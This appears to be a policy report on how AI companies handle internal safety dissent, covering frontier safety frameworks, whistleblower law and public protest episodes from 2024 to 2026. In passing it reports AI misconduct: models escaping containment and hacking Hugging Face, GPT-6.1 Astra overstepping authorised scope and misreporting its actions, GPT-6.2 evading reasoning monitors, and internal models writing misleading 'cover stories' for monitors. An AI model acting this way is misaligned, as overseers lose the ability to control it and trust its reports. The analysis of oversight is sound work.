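Experts who agreed on a probability could still disagree about what to do. One participant classed as a sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were far too high. Under the earlier formula, an adjudicator should hold a project when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. This participant's threshold for *C*/*L* was below 1 per cent, so most of the dispute about likelihood did not affect his view of what policy should be.

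Someone more worried about the harm from delay would set the threshold higher. The loss from falling behind a rival country or company is part of *C*, and engineers have no special knowledge of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of national security professionals. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 111. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The respondents aren't AI researchers, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, but it is one of the few that asked people to compare the risk with their own tolerance.

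An adjudicator inside a company has to rule on one model, but the estimates for 2100 cover everything that all developers might do. If 200 releases shared the risk equally, a total risk of 20 per cent would mean about 0.1 per cent for each release, and a total of 0.12 per cent would mean about 0.0006 per cent. She would have to choose between those figures and then decide whether that risk was too high. Few industry documents include guidance on how to do this.

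### The thresholds in company policies

Companies have instead written capability thresholds. A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, the company imagines how a model could contribute to a disaster, identifies the abilities the model would need, tests for those abilities, and adds security or restrictions on use if the model has them.

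This avoids asking how likely a disaster is. A sceptic and a concerned expert who disagree about extinction might still agree on whether a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Such tests are also among the few things that both camps in the 2023 exercise said would inform them.

Most of the criteria are worded as short phrases. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps actors with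 low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline is useful because it rules out one argument. If the comparison were with whatever tools exist today, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last, and none might ever cross the threshold. The words "meaningful" and "significantly" leave room for other arguments. Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 10 per cent of the time without a model and 18 per cent of the time with it. An evaluator could call this significant because the success rate has nearly doubled, while her manager could reply that most novices still fail. They would agree on the measurement but disagree about what "significantly" requires, much as FAA specialists and managers could disagree about how far Boeing had to "minimise" a danger.

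Some companies prefer qualitative thresholds. Microsoft writes that these give it "important flexibility" while knowledge of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check but measure the danger less directly, just as a voltage reading was easier to take than the depth of a crack but less direct.

### Three objections to one release

An invented case shows how far these texts reach. An evaluator at an AI company objects to the release of a new model.

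In the simplest version, the company's framework requires a biological-weapons test before release, and managers have scheduled the release before the test will finish. An adjudicator can settle this compliance dispute by comparing the two dates. She could also check whether the right people approved the right documents. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how each kind of severe harm might occur. An employee who found that the group had never approved one of these accounts would have a strong case without knowing any biology.

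Suppose instead that the company finished the test and the model passed. The evaluator argues that the threshold concerns novices, whereas this model mainly helps trained biologists, who are fewer but more dangerous. Her objection is an adequacy dispute. The framework provides a test result and a stated scenario for both sides to argue about, and some frameworks have a separate, higher threshold for help to experts. But the framework doesn't establish whether the company set the threshold in the right place.

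Or she may think that the model recognised it was being tested and hid what it can do. No reading of the framework will settle this hazard dispute. Several companies list deception among the abilities they evaluate, but an instruction to test for it is of limited use when the parties disagree about whether to believe the tests. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that an apparent pass may itself be a sign of deception.

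### Who can change the threshold

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, eight describe conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for the company to update its policy.

AI companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. The thresholds rest on only a few years of tests, and a company that finds a better test should use it. The NRC also replaced its limit for cracked steam generator tubes once inspectors could no longer apply the old one. But the NRC was regulating plants that other people owned, while an AI company that revises its framework is setting the limit for a model it builds and earns revenue from.

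Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the February 2026 revision, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, rivals with weaker safeguards will set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

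The argument is serious, but whether it is right depends on how far ahead the rivals are and what they would do, not on what a particular model can do. A dissenter who could have shown in January that the policy required a pause might have had no case in March, even though the model and its test results were the same. The agreed ductility test for Westinghouse's shield building wall lost its force in much the same way.

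Anthropic had already written a smaller exception of this kind. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that the company allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He expects companies in general to resist firm triggers because these expose the trade-offs managers make and limit their discretion under competitive pressure. A trigger that trips too easily creates pressure to relax the standard, and one that trips too late lets harm build up unnoticed.

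California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that defines how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Staff in a dispute can therefore hold the company to a public text, and any material change made during the dispute would have to be published. SB 53 lets each company decide how high to set its thresholds.

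The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company therefore has to write down its next threshold before it has a model that crosses it and a launch date for that model.

### Why there is no code for models yet

Standards bodies and governments have mostly written standards for managing risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes the management system an organisation should have for AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary risk management framework. An auditor can use documents like these to check whether a company assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records, but they set no numerical threshold for when a capability is dangerous.

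Navaie explains why a numerical target would be hard to write. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they can use that target because aviation has records of past failures, well-defined ways for parts to fail, and fairly constant conditions. Research on aligning advanced AI has none of these. Users can also ask a general-purpose model to do a practically unlimited range of things, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

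He instead proposes a code for research claims, with eight principles for how researchers document and check evidence. Under such a code, an auditor could find that a safety claim was poorly supported but couldn't certify that a model was safe. Hopenfeld's panel similarly asked whether the staff's analysis of steam generator tubes was technically defensible.

Navaie's pilot study suggests that even this would be a large change. He examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28 per cent, and he did all the coding himself. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks. The code committee for the invented vessel could draw on tests that many laboratories had repeated, but an AI committee that met today would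 have to rely heavily on results that only the original researchers had checked, some of whom work for the companies it would be writing for.

A standards body doesn't need perfect evidence to specify how long before release a company must finish its tests, how much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities, and who may see the results. Some disputes about whether testing was adequate would then become disputes about whether the company followed the rules. The rules wouldn't determine what level of ability makes a model too dangerous to release.

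### Who receives a complaint

A criterion does little for a dissenter unless someone is required to apply it. Anthropic set up an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees file reports on an outside company's platform and get a password for adding documents and exchanging messages later. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, but an employee who distrusts that officer can go to the board of directors instead. Critics questioned the independence of this route because the director designated to receive such reports was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive.

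This line is for reporting non-compliance, so its scope closely matches the distinction between kinds of dispute. The evaluator whose company skipped a test can use it. If she instead thinks the threshold is too high or the model is deceiving everyone, she has no breach to report and must turn to her manager, an internal discussion channel or another company procedure.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers more. When OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version in January 2026, it said the policy protects employees who raise issues "about AI safety, applicable laws, or company policies". The policy therefore seems to cover worries about a hazard even if nobody broke a rule. It also prohibits retaliation, and an anonymous line has been open to staff at all hours since April 2024.

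The announcement is less clear about who would judge such a worry. OpenAI assigns reports of "potential legal or policy violations" to its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and may share some with the board's audit committee. These groups are well suited to investigating a breach, but none is an obvious choice to decide whether a model can hide its abilities, and OpenAI mentions no panel of specialists like the NRC's. As announced, this is a reporting channel rather than a formal dissent process.

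Outside critics have focused on independence. Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes OpenAI's channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, adds that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

Comparison with other companies is difficult. According to AIWI, in January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish. Google DeepMind publishes its capability thresholds, but AIWI doesn't list it among the companies with a public reporting policy. Its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta didn't answer Transformer's questions about releasing one. One company, which AIWI's founder declined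 to name, responded to the group's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to that by late 2025. Without these figures, outsiders cannot make even the rough estimates that the NRC's incomplete files allow.

### What the law protects

Legislators have given employees of AI companies more protection than they had in 2024, when departing OpenAI employees could lose vested shares under their exit agreements for criticising the company. The laws differ in what an employee must believe to be protected.

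| Law | What the employee must believe | What the report must concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe it | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Reasonable belief | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force; not specific to AI |
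| EU AI Act, with the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive | Reasonable grounds to believe the information was true | A breach of the act | Protection applies since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Good faith, in AIWI's summary | AI risks, including security vulnerabilities | Bill before Congress |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places new duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Employees of those developers will probably have more violations to report, whatever they think about the underlying danger.

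Courts can apply all these tests without deciding who is right about the hazard. Suppose the evaluator reports to California's attorney general that her company's model conceals its abilities, and the company fires her. A judge would look at what she had seen, whether competent people could draw her conclusion from it, and whether the danger was specific. Even if an expert testified against her that the risk was 0.12 per cent, she might win, because a mistaken belief can still be reasonable. She would then have a remedy for losing her job, but the company could go on selling the model.

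"Good faith" is easier to satisfy than "reasonable cause" because it mainly requires sincerity. It would protect an employee who honestly believed a weak argument, but would not have protected the false reporters in the Hamburg experiment, who knew they were lying. Sincere mistakes are the more likely problem in AI companies, and a "reasonable cause" test filters out more of them.

The European rule is the narrowest for someone with a new worry because it covers only breaches of law. The evaluator would need to connect her fear of deception to a duty in the AI Act, such as a developer's obligation to assess serious risks. Employees who can make that connection can use a secure reporting tool that the EU launched in late 2025. Others may be tempted, as described earlier, to present a dispute about a hazard as a rule violation.

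American law also has a gap. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that conventional categories such as public health might cover some catastrophic risks but not more exotic ones, such as those from AI systems that are unusually good at persuasion. SB 53 also covers fewer people than the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who found a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

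The federal bill would protect individual employees the most. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against such reports, let employees sue in open court instead of going to private arbitration, and award double back pay to those who won. In late 2025, Transformer wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping the states from regulating AI.

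SB 53 comes closest to requiring a formal dissent process. A large developer must give the same staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The danger doesn't have to be one that a framework mentions. The developer must update the person who reported it every month on its investigation and response, and inform its officers and directors at least every quarter. It still chooses who investigates, what would count as proof and whether to ship the model in the meantime.

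## Disputes inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Staff at AI companies have fought their best-known safety disputes in open letters, resignation posts and newspaper essays. Press coverage of these episodes does not mention any company panel or written ruling on an objection. Executives have often replied that they agree with the dissenters, then kept building. Managers did not ignore the objections, but no objection stopped a model by itself. In the clearest case of a company holding a model back, OpenAI acted on its own test results.

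### The right to criticise

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation on the online forum LessWrong. He had refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Vox published an investigation of these agreements on 17 May. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and its chief executive Sam Altman promised the next day that no former employee would lose vested shares. The company then dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement.

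On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers up to and including human extinction, and asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks. They did not ask anyone to rule on the dangers or to stop a particular model.

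A spokesperson for OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to a new safety committee and an anonymous reporting line that had opened two months earlier. This met part of the request for a process but did not address the argument about danger. Google did not respond to journalists. The exit agreements were the only contested practice that changed quickly, and they had changed before the letter appeared, after one man's refusal and a press investigation. In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI took this compliance dispute outside the company by filing a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that the agreements had broken federal whistleblower law. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the regulator acted on the complaint.

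Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. Five of the 13 still worked for one of the companies, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed openly. He still works there and leads a research team, but his case alone can't show what would have happened to the other four if they had given their names.

Some staff had argued internally before they went public. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left the company in 2024. He wrote afterwards that he had been disagreeing with its leadership and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). His complaint was about priorities, and no document specified how much safety work was enough.

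### A request no single company could grant

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Later that month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

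This was a hazard dispute on the largest scale, and no written criterion defined how fast was too fast. Nobody could have adjudicated it either, because no manager has authority over rival companies. A perfect dissent process at OpenAI could have slowed only OpenAI. Anthropic had already argued, when it dropped its pledge to pause, that a careful developer who stops alone may make things worse. An open letter was a sensible way to ask for something that several companies had to do together.

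The thousand signatories followed the same news and read one another's messages, so their judgements were not independent. Signing in a crowd is also easier than signing a technical memorandum alone. Executives learned from the number of signatures how many of their staff were worried, which they needed to know, but the number added little evidence about how dangerous the models were.

The executives mostly agreed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman quickly agreed. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times. Two attendees said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards.

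Companies have usually treated the lack of a standard as a reason to let work proceed, since nobody can show that it breaks a rule. Altman's proposal would reverse that default and make the lack of a standard a reason to hold back. But he made the slowdown conditional on rivals joining in, so until they do, the default is still to proceed. Two people told the New York Times that companies feared an agreement to slow down might break competition law. Competition from China gives companies another reason to hesitate to slow down.

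Some work stopped that autumn, though not in response to the letter. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The letter, with a thousand signatures, had not led to a pause in the previous two months. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That delay is closer to what the signatories wanted, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

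### Resigning in public

By the time of that letter, resigning in public was already a familiar form of dissent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not explain exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the same week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT and doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises about how the adverts would work, Tech Brew (2026) reported. Somebody could later check whether OpenAI had kept those promises, but an adjudicator would first have had to ask Sharma what he was contesting.

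Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In an interview the next day, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had increased his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them. He described his decision as gradual and largely emotional. His objection was to the danger of AI development, and it is not clear that Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy would have covered it.

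The Irish Times reports no reply from Anthropic to Coxon. In an essay published four days later, Amodei accepted the general concern about speed but did not rule on Coxon's claims. Coxon's colleagues had evidently been making the same objection internally, but where nobody had a duty to answer it. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a staff group chat.

Several people who kept their jobs then spoke publicly under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting exercise had put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent. Anthropic's managers could see that Hubinger was sincere and well informed, but they had no better way to check his figure than the exercise had provided.

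David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI later that autumn is more surprising, because he had helped to draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes passages from his Atlantic essay in which he blames the company's culture, which he says starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the framework in those passages.

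Robinson also wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, but Robinson thought advanced AI needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He proposed that companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that nobody build much more capable systems until new science can ensure they behave safely when unobserved.

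Robinson's second proposal amounts to a default rule of holding until researchers have solved a scientific problem. That rule would be hard to apply without a test for whether they had solved it, so he may need a specific rule more than his essay suggests. But his departure is evidence against the idea that writing a framework settles disputes about danger, because he helped to write OpenAI's framework and still thought the company was taking too much risk.

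An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Robinson in general terms, saying the company was making sure that its models didn't become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. OpenAI had done both within the previous few months, but the reply did not address whether the company could recognise when a model became too capable, which was the harder part of Robinson's argument.

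Resigning takes a greater sacrifice than adding a signature. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and people rarely do that for an argument they don't believe. But someone who is sincerely wrong could take the same risk, so a resignation is better evidence of conviction than of accuracy. Dissenters who resign also lose the chance to see the next test result from inside the company.

### Three dismissals

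On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. OpenAI later told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

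The three dispute this. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", and all three suspect that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working closely with outside researchers. Their accounts of what happened differ from one another, according to their letter and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The three write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time".

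Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

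Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had received access to for recruiting work. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without a distinguishing label. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

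The argument about their conduct is, or should be, a compliance dispute. An independent reviewer with the policy, the messages and the access logs could probably establish most of the facts in a few days. Wang's account is especially easy to check, because IT departments normally keep requests to remove access. But a written rule can't settle a dispute in public if only one side has both the rule and the evidence, and OpenAI has not published the clauses it relied on or the acts it objected to. The coverage also mentions no outside reviewer or appeal.

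Both accounts have weaknesses. The three defend themselves largely by appealing to the working norms of the time, but an employee can follow those norms and still break written policy. But if OpenAI was drafting rules for the investigation while it was under way, Korbak may have broken a rule that did not exist when he acted, or one that nobody could have interpreted with confidence. An older, more general policy could also have applied throughout. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the details, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissal was fair or a pretext.

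The two sides publicly disagreed much less about danger. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access, preserve its models' monitorability, and support open discussion with outside researchers. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did "not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three had also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had described one form of monitorability as fragile and getting worse.

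Two events in November help show the agreement's value. METR was one of four groups that signed up to place evaluators inside OpenAI, although the three had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But not every employee can talk freely to the evaluators. Apollo Research, another of the four groups, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

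The three had asked OpenAI not to proceed with developments that further reduced monitorability. In some tests, the next model OpenAI released was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this finding from OpenAI's own safety report. The finding applies only to some tests, and OpenAI could argue that its other safeguards made up the difference. But if it did strongly agree with the recommendation, its staff are entitled to ask how it weighed that result before the release.

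The dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI was right about all three. Colleagues who don't know why the three were fired will avoid conduct that resembles theirs, including permitted conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by explaining the general rule without discussing the individuals. The three asked for such an explanation so that, as they put it, no one would have to guess where the line was.

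### A model that missed the bar

A few days before the dismissals, OpenAI had shown that test results could stop a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

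The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its actions to users. But it had improved at persisting with hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. A manager could therefore have argued that the new model was better on balance.

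OpenAI already had written tests for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the previous model, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about authorised scope and one about reporting its actions. If the tests are the same, two people can agree that a model has got worse without agreeing about the risk of human extinction. People who think safety decisions need a written standard would expect this.

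OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers flagged the model's behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This was probably not a case of dissent, since nobody has described a manager who wanted to release the model anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders accept or reject the recommendations with oversight from a board committee. The coverage doesn't explain whether that procedure applied here or who made the final decision.

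It is also unclear how definite the standard was. Jain named the subjects on which GPT-6.1 fell short but gave no pass mark. The missing number matters because OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the safety report thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

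OpenAI held back one model partly because of how it reported its work, then released the next one although its reporting had also got worse in at least one respect. These decisions may be consistent, since leaving out an obstacle is probably less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, and the decline may have been smaller. But an employee who objected to the release could not have proved a breach without knowing how much decline the bar allowed. The GPT-6.1 case is good evidence that a company will act on test results when doing so is to its disadvantage, but weaker evidence that it has a codified standard in the strict sense.

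### Doubts about models nobody has released

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

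Their main worry is hard to test for. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. One researcher argued that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety schemes would then stop working. The invented evaluator in the previous section had much the same worry, which no pass mark can resolve.

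Mills does not say how many employees hold this view, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real and involves both companies, but not that most staff are on one side.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training. This is a reasoned answer to the employees who favour internal use only, because a model that can deceive its monitors could also do harm inside the company. The reply gives more support to those who want training to stop. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited the delay in training.

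OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The company had described these requirements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

If OpenAI applies these reviews strictly, the default will change, and a model will stay where it is until somebody makes the case for moving it, much as a submarine stays in port until the Navy has its records. What that case must contain is less settled. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before certain advanced training runs continue. But the company, which both writes and judges the evidence, called full safety cases an "aspirational north star"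 and was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

Under the new requirements, employees can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement about disclosing it. EconoTimes mentions no similar route for an employee who thinks a model should fail its review. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, so a hold is technically possible. An employee in a dispute about a hazard needs to know who can give that instruction and on what grounds.

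The latest proposal would supply some of the missing numbers. InfoCom reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. OpenAI suggests basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

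Perplexity gives a definite number, but Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Like the voltage limit for steam generator tubes, perplexity is at best an indirect measure of danger. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

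### Where the dissent went

Amodei and Altman adopted the signatories' language, which they probably would not have done if these dissents had been noise. Staff also claim some influence on politics. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and Curi reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. They may be claiming too much credit, since OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology.

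The evidence for a veto is even weaker. Training resumed in October, GPT-6.2 went on sale in November, and nobody has described a rule that would have let an objection delay either one. The dissenters won agreement in principle, but the contested work mostly continued. Executives could easily agree with a general call for caution because it didn't commit them to a decision about any particular model.

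Any influence the staff had seems to have come largely from their value to employers. Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers are extremely scarce and that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that might lose such people has to listen to them whether or not they are right. A junior employee who noticed a flaw in a test would have far less leverage, even with a better argument. Public pressure can worsen this imbalance, which an adjudicator is supposed to correct.

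Public dissent also leaves out technical detail. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI, and other departing staff may face similar limits. A dissenter can publish a general warning much more safely than the test result behind it, so readers lack the evidence they need to judge the warning. Hopenfeld's panel, by contrast, could examine the staff's data on steam generator tubes.

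Going public had the advantage of reaching several companies at once and drawing the attention of legislators with power over all of them. It may also have made other kinds of scrutiny more likely, including lawsuits, in which a court can demand documents that an open letter could not obtain. California sued OpenAI in November over incidents in which the state alleges a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

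Most of these disputes concerned hazards for which there was no written standard. The employees also lacked an adjudicator who was obliged to answer them, and the NRC cases suggest that this mattered at least as much. Ma had no American code for the AP1000's wall, yet he filed his objection internally and received a detailed written reply. The comparison is rough, because civil servants and AI researchers have different careers, and Ma was not asking the whole industry to slow down. Even so, his case shows that an organisation can handle a hazard dispute internally when no rule covers it.

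### Disputes that nobody hears about

All these episodes became public because somebody resigned, lost a job, signed a letter or spoke to a reporter. If an engineer persuades her manager to delay a launch by a week and repeat a test, neither has any reason to tell the press. GPT-6.1 became news partly because OpenAI had been planning a major launch. A company could drop a less prominent model after an internal argument without anyone outside noticing.

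Suppose one company has 200 serious safety disputes a year and settles 195 of them to both sides' satisfaction, while another has ten and settles five. If each unsettled dispute leads to an angry resignation or a leak, the two companies would look the same in the newspapers, even though the first settles a much larger share of its disputes.

The bias can also run the other way, because an employee who gives up or fears losing her job leaves no more trace than one who wins the argument. The public episodes therefore can't show how often dissent succeeds inside AI companies, or whether disputes about compliance go better than disputes about hazards. They are better evidence of what happens after an internal discussion has failed, or when no suitable one was available.

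## Ways to decide when experts disagree about the hazard

An AI company can't wait for its experts to agree about a danger before deciding whether to release a model, but it can decide beforehand how to proceed if they disagree. Engineers, regulators and AI developers have used five methods for this: structured elicitation of expert judgement, independent panels that answer in writing, safety cases, triggers agreed in advance, and holds that expire. None of them needs a written technical standard. They differ most in whose view prevails if the disagreement is never resolved.

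### Mapping the disagreement

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the industry, each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their estimates differed widely for many plants, and large earthquakes are too rare in the region for anyone to have checked either set against experience.

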